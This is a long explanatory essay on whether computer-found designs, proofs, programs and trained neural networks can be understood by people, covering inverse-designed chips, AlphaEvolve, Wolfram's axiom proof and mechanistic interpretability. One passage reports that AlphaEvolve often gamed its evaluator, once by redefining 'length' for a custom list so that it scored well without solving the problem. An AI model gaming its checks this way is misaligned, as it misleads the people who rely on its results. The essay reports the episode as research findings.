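Antenna evolution is an early form of inverse design, in which an engineer specifies how a device should behave and a computer finds a structure that behaves that way. Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues, mostly at Princeton University, applied inverse design to wireless chips in a December 2024 paper in *Nature Communications*. Besides transistors, these chips contain flat pieces of metal that guide, split, combine or radiate very high-frequency waves. Engineers usually design these pieces by starting with a standard shape and adjusting its dimensions.

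The Princeton group treated the metal as a picture in which each pixel is either metal or empty. A picture of 20 by 20 pixels would have 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, possible layouts. To score one properly, a computer has to solve Maxwell's equations, which govern electric and magnetic fields, and this is too slow to repeat for millions of candidates. So the group solved them for a large set of example layouts and trained a neural network on the results. The network predicts from a picture how much of a wave entering at each connection will come out at every other connection and how much will bounce back. A search algorithm then changes pixels until the predictions match what the engineer asked for.

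This takes minutes. The group built and measured working amplifiers that contained structures found this way. The structures look like random blots. Sengupta said in Princeton's announcement that humans "cannot really understand them", though they can work better than conventional ones. He also said the method still makes mistakes that human designers have to correct.

His statement is true in that an engineer looking at the picture can't point to a piece of metal and say what it is for. Removing one pixel may change the currents everywhere, so the structure doesn't divide into parts with separate functions. But the statement is also misleading, because she can calculate those currents as accurately as she likes and predict how the structure will behave at a frequency nobody has tried, which makes it more predictable than most natural objects. The neural network isn't an obstacle either,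 because she can check its final answer by solving Maxwell's equations once.

She can also prove things about every possible layout without understanding any of them. Suppose an engineer asks for a metal structure with three connections that wastes no energy and never reflects a wave back where it came from. No search will find one, provided it uses ordinary materials, in which waves travel equally well in both directions. Let *t*₁₂ be the fraction of the power that passes between connections 1 and 2, and so on. Since nothing is lost or reflected,

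*t*₁₂ + *t*₁₃ = 1, *t*₁₂ + *t*₂₃ = 1, *t*₁₃ + *t*₂₃ = 1,

so all three fractions must be one half. Now send waves of the same frequency into connections 1 and 2 together. Both contribute to the output at connection 3, where they reinforce or cancel each other depending on their timing. The outputs at 1 and 2 don't depend on the timing, because each comes from a single wave. The total power coming out would therefore change with the timing while the power going in stayed the same, which is impossible.

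The Princeton structures are therefore hard to understand in the sense that an engineer can calculate how they behave but has no account of why each part is there. This matters much more when she wants to reuse a good idea in the next chip than when she wants to know whether this one will work.

### Physicists who went looking for the idea

Some physicists have treated the explanation as the main product of a search. In 2025, Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published a collection of computer-found designs for gravitational-wave detectors. The LIGO detectors send laser light along two perpendicular arms, each four kilometres long, and measure tiny changes in the difference between the arms' lengths. Krenn and his colleagues had a computer adjust a large network of simulated lasers and mirrors to maximise its sensitivity within realistic limits, such as a limit on laser power.

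The best designs could in theory observe up to 50 times the volume of space that the best human design could. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so a 50-fold gain means seeing about 3.7 times as far. These results come from simulation, and nobody has built one of the detectors.

Some of the 50 designs used known techniques. The three physicists analysed some of the best in enough detail to identify ideas that were new to them, and released the whole collection partly so that others could work on the rest. A minority of the designs have a published explanation of their physics, although a computer can predict the sensitivity of all 50. Adhikari has said the first results looked alien to him and that understanding a design could take months.

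Krenn had earlier worked with computer-found designs in quantum optics, where researchers try to produce particular combinations of entangled photons, particles of light whose measured properties are linked. From about 2014, he and colleagues in Vienna used a program to assemble simulated experiments from standard components. Some of the solutions puzzled them, and one led them to a general method of producing entanglement that they hadn't thought of. They then found a better way to draw such experiments.

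In the new drawings, each dot is a photon detector, and each line is a source that can send one photon to each of the two detectors it joins. The experimenters keep only the events in which every detector receives exactly one photon. With four detectors at the corners of a square, this happens when either the top and bottom sources both fire or the left and right sources do. If the first pair produces red photons and the second pair produces blue ones, the four photons must be all red or all blue. As long as nothing else reveals which pair of sources fired, the result is an entangled state that combines both possibilities.

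Anyone who understands the drawing can extend it. Adding two sources of green photons along the diagonals gives a third possibility, all green. A fourth colour is impossible, because four dots can be paired off in only three ways. The mathematician Ilya Bogdanov proved that with six or more detectors even three colours are impossible, unless unwanted combinations cancel each other out. So people can predict and explain what such an experiment does, modify it, and prove limits on it.

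Krenn and colleagues built this into a program called Theseus, published in 2021. It starts with all possible lines and adjusts their strengths until the experiment produces the desired state. It then deletes a line, readjusts the others, and repeats this until any further deletion would spoil the result. What remains is often small enough for a physicist to see the principle. The deletion has a similar effect to the penalty on connections that made evolved neural networks more modular, but Theseus was designed to delete lines so that people could understand the result.

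Even a clear drawing explains only one experiment. Sören Arlt, Krenn and colleagues trained a language model to write short computer programs that take a number of photons and output an experiment design for that many photons. If a program works for four, six and eight photons, it has probably captured a general rule, which a physicist can read in the code and try on ten. The method worked for some families of quantum states, including some for which nobody had known a general construction, and failed for others. These programs were short and written in an ordinary programming language, but that doesn't settle whether people can generally read the programs that machines find.

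### Comparing the cases

No one seems to have counted how many computer-found devices people have explained. The cases here are too few and too unusual to give a rate, but they can be compared by grade.

| Device | Predict | Explain | Modify | Prove |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thompson's tone circuit | on its own chip, near 31 °C | all but one step | by searching again | no, but a good argument for reliability |
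| The ten oscillators | only with the original parts | no | no | no |
| ST5 antenna | yes | the physics, but not each bend | by searching again | not needed |
| Princeton structures | yes | the physics, but not each pixel | by searching again | limits that apply to every layout |
| 50 gravitational-wave detectors | yes, in simulation | some of them | where someone has explained them | general physical limits |
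| Quantum optics drawings | yes | often | often | yes, for some families |

The biggest difference is between searches that scored designs on real hardware and searches that scored them in a model. Thompson, Bird and Layzell never identified the physical effects behind the behaviour they couldn't explain. The other searches used models, so they could use only physics that people had already written down. This makes a design's behaviour easy to predict as long as the model is accurate, which is probably why engineers could use the antennas and wireless chips with some confidence.

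Engineers can have a good model of a device and still be unable to explain it. The Princeton structures and the quantum optics experiments both obey well-known equations, but only the experiments are often easy to explain. Krenn's group chose a representation in which every line has a meaning, and made the computer remove unnecessary lines. Engineers could try something similar with wireless chips by rewarding layouts that they can divide into familiar parts, but they would probably have to give up some performance.

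## Can people read the programs and proofs that machines find?

Thompson's chip depends on physical effects that nobody can fully observe. A program that only compares and moves numbers can't make use of a warm corner or a nearby soldering iron, and anyone can print it out and read all of it. But a program found by search can still be hard to explain, even when it fits on one page, as Danny Hillis, the computer scientist who later wrote about the "Entanglement", discovered.

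### Sorting sixteen numbers

Hillis evolved sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of exchanges, each of which compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. The list must sort the numbers whatever order they start in. Mathematicians had competed to sort 16 numbers with the fewest exchanges. Bose and Nelson needed 65 in 1962 and conjectured that nobody could do better, but others got down to 63 and then 62, and Green reached 60 in 1969.

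*Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure* (Hillis, 1990) described a search with 65,536 sorting networks at a time. The first 32 exchanges came from networks people had already found, and the rest were random. The computer scored each network by the share of test lists it sorted correctly, discarded the worse half, and combined pieces of the survivors with a few random changes. After up to 5,000 generations, the best network had 65 exchanges, no better than the human record of 1962.

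The search kept getting stuck, and most tests had become so easy that they no longer separated good networks from better ones. So Hillis bred the tests as well. Each "parasite" was a group of 10 to 20 test lists, and it scored a point for every list that the network it was testing failed to sort. Once many networks shared a weakness, tests that exploited it spread. The best network from these runs had 61 exchanges, one more than Green's.

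Such a network is easy to prove correct. Sixteen different numbers can arrive in 16! (about 2 × 10¹³) orders, but we only need to test the 2¹⁶ = 65,536 lists of 0s and 1s. Suppose a network fails on some list and leaves a larger number *u* ahead of a smaller number *v*. Replace every number above *v* with 1 and all the others with 0. The exchanges treat the new list in the same way, so the network leaves a 1 ahead of a 0. Any network that fails therefore fails on a list of 0s and 1s.

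In his 1998 book *The Pattern on the Stone*, Hillis wrote that he had carefully examined the instructions of his evolved sorting programs and did not understand them. He had no explanation of how they worked that was simpler than the instructions, and he thought there might be no way to divide the programs into understandable parts.

People often repeat this remark without asking how well anyone understands Green's network, which does the same job. Its first 32 exchanges have a good explanation. If the positions are numbered from 0 to 15 in binary, the first round compares those that differ only in the first digit, the second compares those that differ only in the second digit, and so on. After these four rounds of eight exchanges, only 168 of the 65,536 patterns of 0s and 1s can still occur. The remaining 28 exchanges look much less regular. The evolved network started with the same 32 exchanges,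 so if the search didn't change them, the fair comparison is between 28 puzzling exchanges found by a person and 29 found by a computer.

Both networks are also hard to modify. Hillis pointed out that almost any change to a working network breaks it, and that there is no obvious way to turn it into another network that is guaranteed to work. Part of the difficulty therefore seems to come from the problem of sorting 16 numbers with very few exchanges, regardless of who or what solves it.

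A later search for sorting programs had a happier result. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published AlphaDev, a system that learned to write short routines in assembly language, the basic instructions that a processor carries out. Its routine for sorting three numbers needed 17 instructions where the existing one needed 18. Call the numbers *A*, *B* and *C*, and suppose that an earlier step has already made sure that *B* is no larger than *C*. The existing routine then found the smallest number by working out

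min(*A*, *B*, *C*).

AlphaDev's routine works out only min(*A*, *B*), which gives the same answer because *C* can't be smaller than *B*.

The researchers explained this trick in the same paper that announced it. Anyone who follows the explanation also knows when the trick would fail. Without the earlier step, for example, the routine would pick 5 as the smallest of 5, 7 and 2. People understood AlphaDev's routine quickly because it differed in one place from a routine they already understood, whereas Hillis had nothing so close to compare his network with.

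### Letting a language model make the changes

Hillis's computer changed its programs at random, and AlphaDev learned from scratch which instructions to add. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, has a language model make the changes instead. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple program to start from, and an evaluator, which is a piece of code that runs a program and scores the result. The search then repeats four steps:

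1. It picks some of the highest-scoring programs so far.
2. It shows them to a language model, along with the description and any advice from the user.
3. The model proposes edits to the code.
4. The evaluator scores the edited programs, and the best join the collection.

AlphaEvolve's developers used it to search for a rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres. They could have trained a neural network to assign the jobs instead, but they preferred a program, partly because engineers can interpret it, debug it and predict what it will do.

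Such code should be more readable than Hillis's, because a language model has learned from code that people wrote for other people to read. It tends to give variables sensible names and divide programs into functions, even though the score doesn't reward this. Flint's argument that search will mostly find tangled programs assumes that search treats all working programs more or less alike, which a language model doesn't do.

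*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) suggests that searching among programs also favours simple results. For example, the network of 50 points with the most links but no triangles or loops of four is highly symmetrical, so a short program can generate it, while most of the mediocre networks have no short program. Similarly, typing random programs produces simple outputs more often than typing random digits does, although here a language model writes the programs.

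Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several. They ran it in two ways, and people could read the results of one much more easily than those of the other.

In search mode, AlphaEvolve looks for programs that are good at searching. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best mathematical object found so far. Programs that explore widely tend to do well at first, and programs that make small refinements take over later, so the final object often comes from a chain of specialised programs. Georgiev and colleagues used this mode when they did not care about interpretability, and reported that the programs "can not easily be interpreted". People can still study an object when the code that found it is hard to follow, and one such object inspired a paper by Tao.

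In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve has to write one program that solves the problem at every size, and the evaluator averages its scores across many sizes. A program that works only for ten points can store a list of good positions, but a program that works for any number of points needs a rule, which people can often read. When the mathematicians wanted interpretable programs, they also showed AlphaEvolve its earlier solutions only for small sizes, which seemed to encourage more fundamental ideas.

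One rule from this mode is simple enough to check by hand. Take a grid of *p* × *p* × *p* points, where *p* is a prime number and lines that leave one side of the grid re-enter on the opposite side. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every possible direction, and mathematicians want to make it as small as they can. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a set of size

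*p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8,

a slight improvement on the best result known.

The rule is based on the (*p* + 1)/2 remainders, including 0, that square numbers can leave when divided by *p*. In every slice of the grid except one, the rule picks one point for each ordered pair of these remainders. That makes ((*p* + 1)/2)² points, or about a quarter of the slice, which explains the *p*³/4 in the formula. When *p* is 5, the remainders are 0, 1 and 4, so four of the slices contain 3² = 9 points each. The rule picks 17 points in the last slice, so the total is 36 + 17 = 53 of the 125 points, which matches the formula.

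Google's reasoning system Deep Think found a formula for the set's size and proved it, and another system, AlphaProof, put the proof into a form a computer could check. In the harder four-dimensional case, Deep Think found a connection to elliptic curves, a well-studied subject, which explained why the formula contained an unusual power of *p*. AlphaProof couldn't do the same for this proof, so the mathematicians checked it themselves. They also noticed that AlphaEvolve's four-dimensional set nearly matched one that people had already published.

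People improved another result by simplifying it. For a related kind of set, AlphaEvolve proposed a construction from complicated surfaces that even Deep Think had trouble analysing. The mathematicians replaced these with simpler surfaces and added some ideas from probability. Their set was better than AlphaEvolve's and beat the previous record. So people learned from a construction that was more complicated than necessary, much as researchers had improved some evolved networks by deleting links.

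These are favourable cases because the readers wanted to understand the results and were leading experts, including one of the world's best-known mathematicians. Some also worked at Google DeepMind. But the cases are good evidence that the same search system can produce legible or illegible programs, depending on what people ask for.

### Who reads the code?

Most users have less time for reading. For *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues gave 11 mathematicians from outside Google access to AlphaEvolve for three months. Some were good programmers and others rarely wrote code. They ran more than 2,300 experiments and published several papers from the results.

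Mathematicians using AlphaEvolve seldom judged an experiment by reading its programs, which could run to more than 1,000 lines. They looked at how the score was changing, at the mathematical object the program had produced, and at pictures of it. The interface also offered summaries written by a language model, which were vague but helped people decide which programs to examine more closely. When mathematicians suspected that a program contained a new idea, they tried to extract it. One left an experiment running partly to see whether simpler solutions would appear.

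Bäuerle and colleagues report that one experiment can generate tens of thousands of programs, which is too many for anyone to read. At one line a second, even 10,000 programs of 1,000 lines each would take almost a year of eight-hour days. Reading only the winning program would take about 17 minutes, and understanding it would take longer. So most of the code went unread because nobody needed to read it, and that is weak evidence about whether anyone could have understood it.

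Not reading the code made failures harder to spot, because AlphaEvolve often found ways to score well without solving the problem. One program defined a new kind of list and changed what "length" meant for it. Anyone who read that definition would see at once that something was wrong, even though the program scored well. The mathematicians mostly dealt with such tricks by noticing suspicious results and rewriting the evaluator.

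*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) measured how the code changes during a run. It covered 121 runs of four openly available systems that work like AlphaEvolve, with 100 rounds of changes per run. On the mathematical problems, the best program at the end was typically 1.33 times as long as the starting program and contained 1.70 times as many numerical constants. On competitive programming problems, where the starting programs were already long, neither the length nor the number of constants changed much.

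A program that grows by a third has not become a monster. The constants are more of a problem for a reader, though. Suppose a program contains the line

step = 0.0371 × width

A reader can see what this line does but not why the number is 0.0371 rather than 0.04. If the search tried many values and kept the one that scored best, the score is the only reason for the choice.

A lot of the improvement seems to come from constants like this. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of the mathematical runs and used a standard method to try 24 settings of their constants, changing nothing else. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the adjusted program scored at least as well as the best program from the whole run. Adjusting an earlier program's constants could therefore match most of what the later rounds of those searches added, so a reader could reasonably concentrate on the earlier program.

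Other details may matter even less. About 30% of the lines that the systems added were identical to lines they had previously deleted. The researchers also took 36 moments when a run had reached a new best score and gave a language model the same instructions ten times. It almost never wrote the same program, but the new programs typically recovered 76% of the score. Someone who studied every line of the original would spend much of the time on choices that could easily have been different.

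These runs were short, and length is a poor measure of readability. Nobody in the study had to predict what an evolved program would do or change it for a new purpose. A proper test would give programmers evolved and hand-written programs for the same problem, without telling them which was which, and compare how well they could predict what each kind would do and adapt it.

Some newer systems also keep a record of their reasons. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDSE*, had a language model search for good processor designs and write down its hypotheses and observations as it went. They argue that this makes every decision in the search traceable. An engineer would prefer such notes to a bare list of scores, but she still has to test the stated reasons, since a design can score well even if the note about it is wrong.

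### A proof that nobody can explain

Wolfram has been trying for 25 years to understand a proof found by a machine, even though proofs ought to be the most legible artefacts, since their purpose is to give reasons.

It concerns the axioms of logic, the few statements from which all the others follow. For more than a century, people had wondered how simple these could be. Wolfram searched systematically through the simplest possible axioms, discarded those that couldn't work, and had a computer try to derive the rest of logic from each one that remained. Wolfram, in *Logic, Explainability and the Future of Understanding*, dates the discovery to 8:31 in the evening on 29 January 2000, when a single axiom appeared on his screen:

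((*a* · *b*) · *c*) · (*a* · ((*a* · *c*) · *a*)) = *c*

The dot can stand for the operation NAND, which gives "false" if both its inputs are true and "true" otherwise.

Anyone can check that NAND obeys this axiom. If *a* is false, then *a* · *b* is true, and so is the whole second half. The first half is the opposite of *c*, and applying NAND to that and "true" gives *c*. If *a* is true, the second half is the opposite of *c*, and the result is again *c*, whatever *b* is.

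Showing that the rest of logic follows from the axiom is much harder. It is easy to see that *a* · *b* = *b* · *a* is true for NAND, but the proof cannot use any knowledge of NAND, because some other operation might obey the axiom and break this rule. The proof has to derive the rule from the axiom purely by rearranging symbols.

The computer took 307 steps to do this for the whole of logic, including 104 to reach *a* · *b* = *b* · *a*. In each step, it takes two equations it already has and uses one to replace part of the other. Often it first has to substitute longer expressions for the letters in both equations to make them match. A computer can check the whole proof almost immediately, and a person who spent ten minutes on each step could check it in about 51 hours.

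In January 2025, Wolfram, in *Who Can Understand the Proof?*, reported that neither he nor anyone else had made much progress in understanding it. He described several attempts:

- He looked for combinations of symbols that occurred often enough to deserve names. Naming them would hardly have shortened the proof.
- He had a computer prove 1,341 other facts about NAND from the same axiom, to see whether the proofs passed through any common landmarks. They shared 49 intermediate results, but these were mostly long and unfamiliar. Assuming all 49 from the start cut the proof of *a* · *b* = *b* · *a* to 51 intermediate results without making it easier to follow.
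- He wrote out that proof using only the original axiom. It took 83,314 steps, and the longest expression along the way had a size of 63,245.
- He asked language models for help. They produced false proofs, often by assuming a rule that NAND doesn't obey, or wrote general essays about the subject.

Wolfram thinks the most likely explanation is computational irreducibility. On this view, people can confirm that the theorem is true by going through the steps, but there is no shorter account of why it is true. He compares the theorem to cellular automaton patterns that die out after exactly 100 steps for no reason that anyone can summarise.

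Wolfram may be right, but his own experiments suggest a less drastic explanation. He shortened one related proof from 56 steps to nine by assuming two extra facts, and still found the steps very hard to follow. Irreducibility can't be the only obstacle to understanding a nine-step proof. People may also lack concepts for what these equations describe. Wolfram compares reading the proof to watching a microprocessor one logic gate at a time. Someone studying a microprocessor can look for larger parts such as adders, but nobody has yet found equivalent parts in this proof.

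The proof may also be longer than it needs to be. When Wolfram tested his software on thousands of results he knew had two-step proofs, it most often took four steps. Mathematicians have sometimes needed centuries to find the idea that made a subject simple, and Wolfram accepts that somebody might find such an idea here, though he doubts it. His experience with language models is also weak evidence about the future, because he was using the models available in January 2025.

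A machine also found the proof of the size of AlphaEvolve's Kakeya set. The proof was long, but it used familiar counting methods that a mathematician could follow. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) cites another readable result, a formula that the computer scientist Donald Knuth obtained using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The formula divides a certain network into routes that each visit every point once, and people can use it to work out the routes themselves at any size. Nothing in the prover that Wolfram used favoured familiar ideas, whereas language models have learned mathematics from people's explanations.

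People disagree about how much mathematicians lose if they can't understand a proof. Wolfram points out that they could add such a theorem to what they already assume and carry on, though mathematics would become more like an experimental science. The philosopher Avigad (2026) argues in *Mathematical Understanding* that people ultimately look to mathematics for understanding, not only for true statements. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) go further and argue that a proof can have either formal correctness or epistemic value without the other. The proof from Wolfram's axiom is close to an example of a formally correct proof without epistemic value, because it shows that the theorem is true but has taught people little they can use elsewhere.

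### Software that nobody has read

People have read the axiom proof and can't understand it. Much of the software that AI agents now write poses a different problem, because there may be too much of it for anyone to read in full. An agent writes some code, runs the tests, and edits the code until the tests pass. The result usually looks like something a colleague might have written, and a competent programmer could probably explain any page of it.

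Suppose a company has five engineers who each spend two hours a day checking code at 300 lines an hour. Together they can read 3,000 lines a day. If they write 2,000 lines a day by hand, they can read all of it. If agents write 30,000 lines a day instead, no human reads 90% of the new code, even though each line is as legible as before.

The company could test whether its engineers can't understand the code or just haven't read it. It could pick unread parts at random, give engineers a day with each, and ask them to predict the part's output in a new case, explain how it works, and make a small change. If they usually succeed, the code is legible and the company only has to decide how much reading to pay for. If they usually fail, reading more parts at the same pace won't be enough. The company should also test parts in combination, since faults can arise between them.

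Engineers who haven't read their code are in a much better position than Wolfram was, because they can choose to read the parts that matter most. They could read all the code that handles payments and rely on tests for the code that draws the menus. They can also ask a language model to explain an unfamiliar part, and then check the explanation against the code. Nobody could check an explanation of Thompson's circuit this way, because its code left out the effects that mattered.

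The choice remains open only while the company has people who can read the code, and they may learn less if they stop writing it. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested this in a randomised trial published in 2026. They recruited 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, who knew Python but not a particular Python library. The programmers did some tasks with the library, half of them with an AI assistant and half without, and then took a quiz on it.

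People with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, against 67% for those without it. The assistant group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Within that group, people who asked for explanations tended to score higher than people who only had the assistant write the code. Shen and Tamkin didn't assign people to use it in a particular way, though, so those who asked for explanations may have already been keener to learn.

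The trial covered one library and a short session, so we can't conclude that programmers who use AI for years will lose the ability to read code. An experienced engineer may also learn a new library well from an assistant. But the result should worry a company that plans to read its agents' code only when something breaks. The engineers it calls on may never have read that kind of code closely before, and they will need longer to find the fault than the people who would once have written it.

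## Are trained neural networks becoming easier or harder to understand?

Anyone who knows the programming language can at least start reading the code that an AI agent writes. The neural network that runs the agent is much harder to read. It repeatedly multiplies numbers by other numbers, called weights, and adds up the results. People write the instructions for this arithmetic, but a search sets the weights.

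The search is easiest to follow in a network that multiplies its input by a single weight, *w*. Suppose *w* is 2, the input is 3 and the correct answer is 9. The network outputs 6, so the squared error is 9. The slope of the error with respect to *w* is 2 × 3 × (6 − 9) = −18, so the error will fall if *w* goes up. If the computer raises *w* by a hundredth of 18, to 2.18, the output becomes 6.54 and the squared error falls to about 6.05. Training repeats this step over many examples, adjusting all of a network's weights at once.

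Engineers design a neural network's architecture (the arrangement of its layers and connections) and choose its objective and training data, though nobody reads all the text that goes into a large language model. Training then searches for the weights, as it did for AlphaZero's network.

### Wolfram's rule arrays

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram replaced the neural network with a rule array, which is simple enough to draw. It is a grid of black and white cells in which each row depends on the row above, as in rule 30, except that different positions can use different rules. In one experiment, every position used one of two rules, and the goal was a pattern that started from one black cell and lasted exactly 50 steps. The computer switched the rule at one random position at a time and kept each change that didn't make the result worse.

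This task has an easy solution. The first rule, number 4, keeps a lone black cell black, so an array that uses only this rule draws a vertical line that never ends. The second rule, number 146, turns a lone black cell white. An engineer can therefore stop the line by putting rule 146 at a single position in its path. To make the pattern last 40 steps instead of 50, she moves that position up ten rows.

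Wolfram's search normally missed this solution. A few of the arrays it found were simple, but most produced a complicated pattern that happened to die out on time. He got similar results when he trained arrays to compute a mathematical function, which took 50,000 attempted changes. He concluded that machine learning samples the complicated behaviour that simple programs produce anyway and keeps pieces that happen to fit the task, rather than building mechanisms. He compared this to building a wall out of whatever stones are lying around instead of making bricks to fit. On this view, people can trace every step of a trained network but will usually find no shorter account of why it works.

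Some of Wolfram's results suggest that legibility depends on the search method. When he started from a uniform array and always made the change that helped most, the search for a pattern with a set lifetime slowly reached a very mechanical solution, but the same method got stuck on the mathematical function. He also built an array by hand that computes rule 30's formula in a way people can follow, though it was bigger than the arrays that search found. So legible arrays exist, but nothing in the search favoured them.

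Wolfram also judged the arrays mostly by looking at pictures of them and seeing what happened when he changed a cell. This may miss a mechanism that becomes visible only when somebody looks for the right thing. He allows for this, since he holds that every irreducible process contains "pockets" of simpler behaviour that people can describe, but he doubts that these will usually be the parts people care about.

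### Adding on a circle

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. Their best-understood case is a small transformer, the type of network used in today's language models. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained it to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 and 50 give 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network had about 226,000 weights, going by its published dimensions.

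Nanda and colleagues found that the network adds numbers modulo 113 by placing them on a circle. Each number *n* sits 14*n*/113 of a turn from the start, ignoring whole turns. The number 100 is at 44/113 of a turn, because 1,400 is 12 × 113 + 44, and 50 is at 22/113. Adding the two gives 66/113, which is the position of 37. The network doesn't have to divide 150 by 113 to get the remainder, 37, because numbers that differ by 113 have the same position on the circle.

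The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and combines two angles *x* and *y* using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

It then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The correct answer scores 1 because the angle is zero.

On a single circle, the correct answer scores 1 and the answer next to it scores 0.998, so a little noise could reverse their order. The network therefore uses five circles, on which the numbers go round 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times, and adds up the five scores. An answer that is close to the correct one on one circle is usually far from it on the others. If all five circles count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6.

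Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. When they replaced the outputs of 433 of its 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas, the error rose by only 3%. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the final scores raised the error a lot. Removing everything except the five frequencies lowered it by 70%, so the parts of the scores that the account left out had, on balance, been increasing the error.

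In the first 1,400 rounds of training, the network memorised its examples and did badly on all other pairs. The circles developed over the next 8,000 rounds. The memorised answers faded and the network started getting new pairs right only after that. The training procedure penalised large weights, and without that penalty or something similar, the networks never learned the general method. Wolfram's arrays had no such penalty, which may be one reason they looked so different. The evolved networks similarly became modular when connections were penalised.

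Nanda, who did most of the reverse-engineering, had two advantages that investigators often lack. The network did only one job, and mathematicians had long ago worked out the theory of sine waves, so he could recognise them. The analysis still took a lot of manual work.

### The wrong explanation can score 75%

Some other networks that do the same job work differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59. Some used the method Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues called the Clock. Others used a method nobody had described before, which they called the Pizza.

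The Pizza method is easiest to see on a clock face. The network finds the point halfway between two numbers, inside the circle, instead of adding their angles. The midpoint of 2 and 4 lies towards 3, as does the midpoint of 1 and 5. The midpoint of 8 and 10 lies towards 9, on the same line through the centre. All three pairs add up to 6 on a clock, so the line gives the answer. The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the centre of the clock. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are different.

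The network makes up for this by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted one such network to a single circle, it got only 32.8% of its answers right, but with three it got 91.4%. Small changes to the networks' size and set-up determined which method they learned. Some ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza method at once, and others used more complicated methods.

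Zhong and colleagues also checked how well each method's formula matched the outputs of a Pizza network, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula accounted for more than 99% of the variation. The Clock formula, which describes a method the network wasn't using, still accounted for about 75%. Someone who knew only about the Clock could easily have concluded from the 75% that this explanation was mostly right. The neuroscientists' methods were similarly misleading about the microprocessor.

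*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the two methods are both approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which says that a few remainders can be enough to identify a number. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, each circle narrows down the possible answers, and together the circles leave only one. If this is correct, people can use one idea to explain both kinds of network, though they would still need to know the details of each to modify it safely.

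### What happened in larger networks

Larger networks perform tasks that no textbook explains, and for some time they showed no sign of becoming easier to interpret as they grew. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested how well more than 1,900 people could interpret units in nine image-recognition networks. Each person saw images that strongly activated one unit and images that barely activated it, then had to say which of two new images would activate the unit more.

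With ordinary photographs as examples, people got about 80% right for every network, where guessing would give 50%. They found the units of the largest network, with 89 million weights, no easier than those of the oldest, GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million. Training on 400 million images instead of one million didn't help either, and people scored lower on the two most recent designs than on GoogLeNet. The 80% also overstates how well people understood the units, because scores dropped sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues chose less extreme images. However, the test covered only single units, so it would have missed any mechanism that was clear only from many units together.

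Studying neurons one at a time may be the wrong way to understand a network. Many researchers think that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, a phenomenon they call superposition. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts if each concept corresponds to a different combination of activity in the two. Someone studying either neuron alone would see it respond to several unrelated things.

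In 2025 Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing*, which describes a method for following a language model's computation on one prompt at a time. Researchers train a stand-in for parts of the model, built from components that are easier to interpret, then trace the computation through the stand-in and draw a graph of the steps. They reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples were among the successes. This was an advance for models of this size, but the researchers themselves judged what counted as satisfying, and an account of the stand-in is accurate for the original model only where the two work in the same way.

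### Training networks to be readable

Another approach is to change the search so that it produces networks that are easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then had only a few connections, which made it harder to spread a concept over many neurons.

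Gao and colleagues set the models 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could do it with everything else held at its average value. These parts, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. Early in the model, one neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later part of the model uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. When the researchers deleted only these nodes, the model did the task badly.

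Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It effectively divides the number of opening brackets by the length of the text so far. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten symbols gives 0.2, and a flat list with one gives 0.1. But a nested list of 20 symbols also gives 0.1, so the model should mistake long nested lists for flat ones. Gao and colleagues tested this and found that the model did make this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers had used their explanation of the circuit to predict a failure nobody had seen before, which is strong evidence that the explanation is right.

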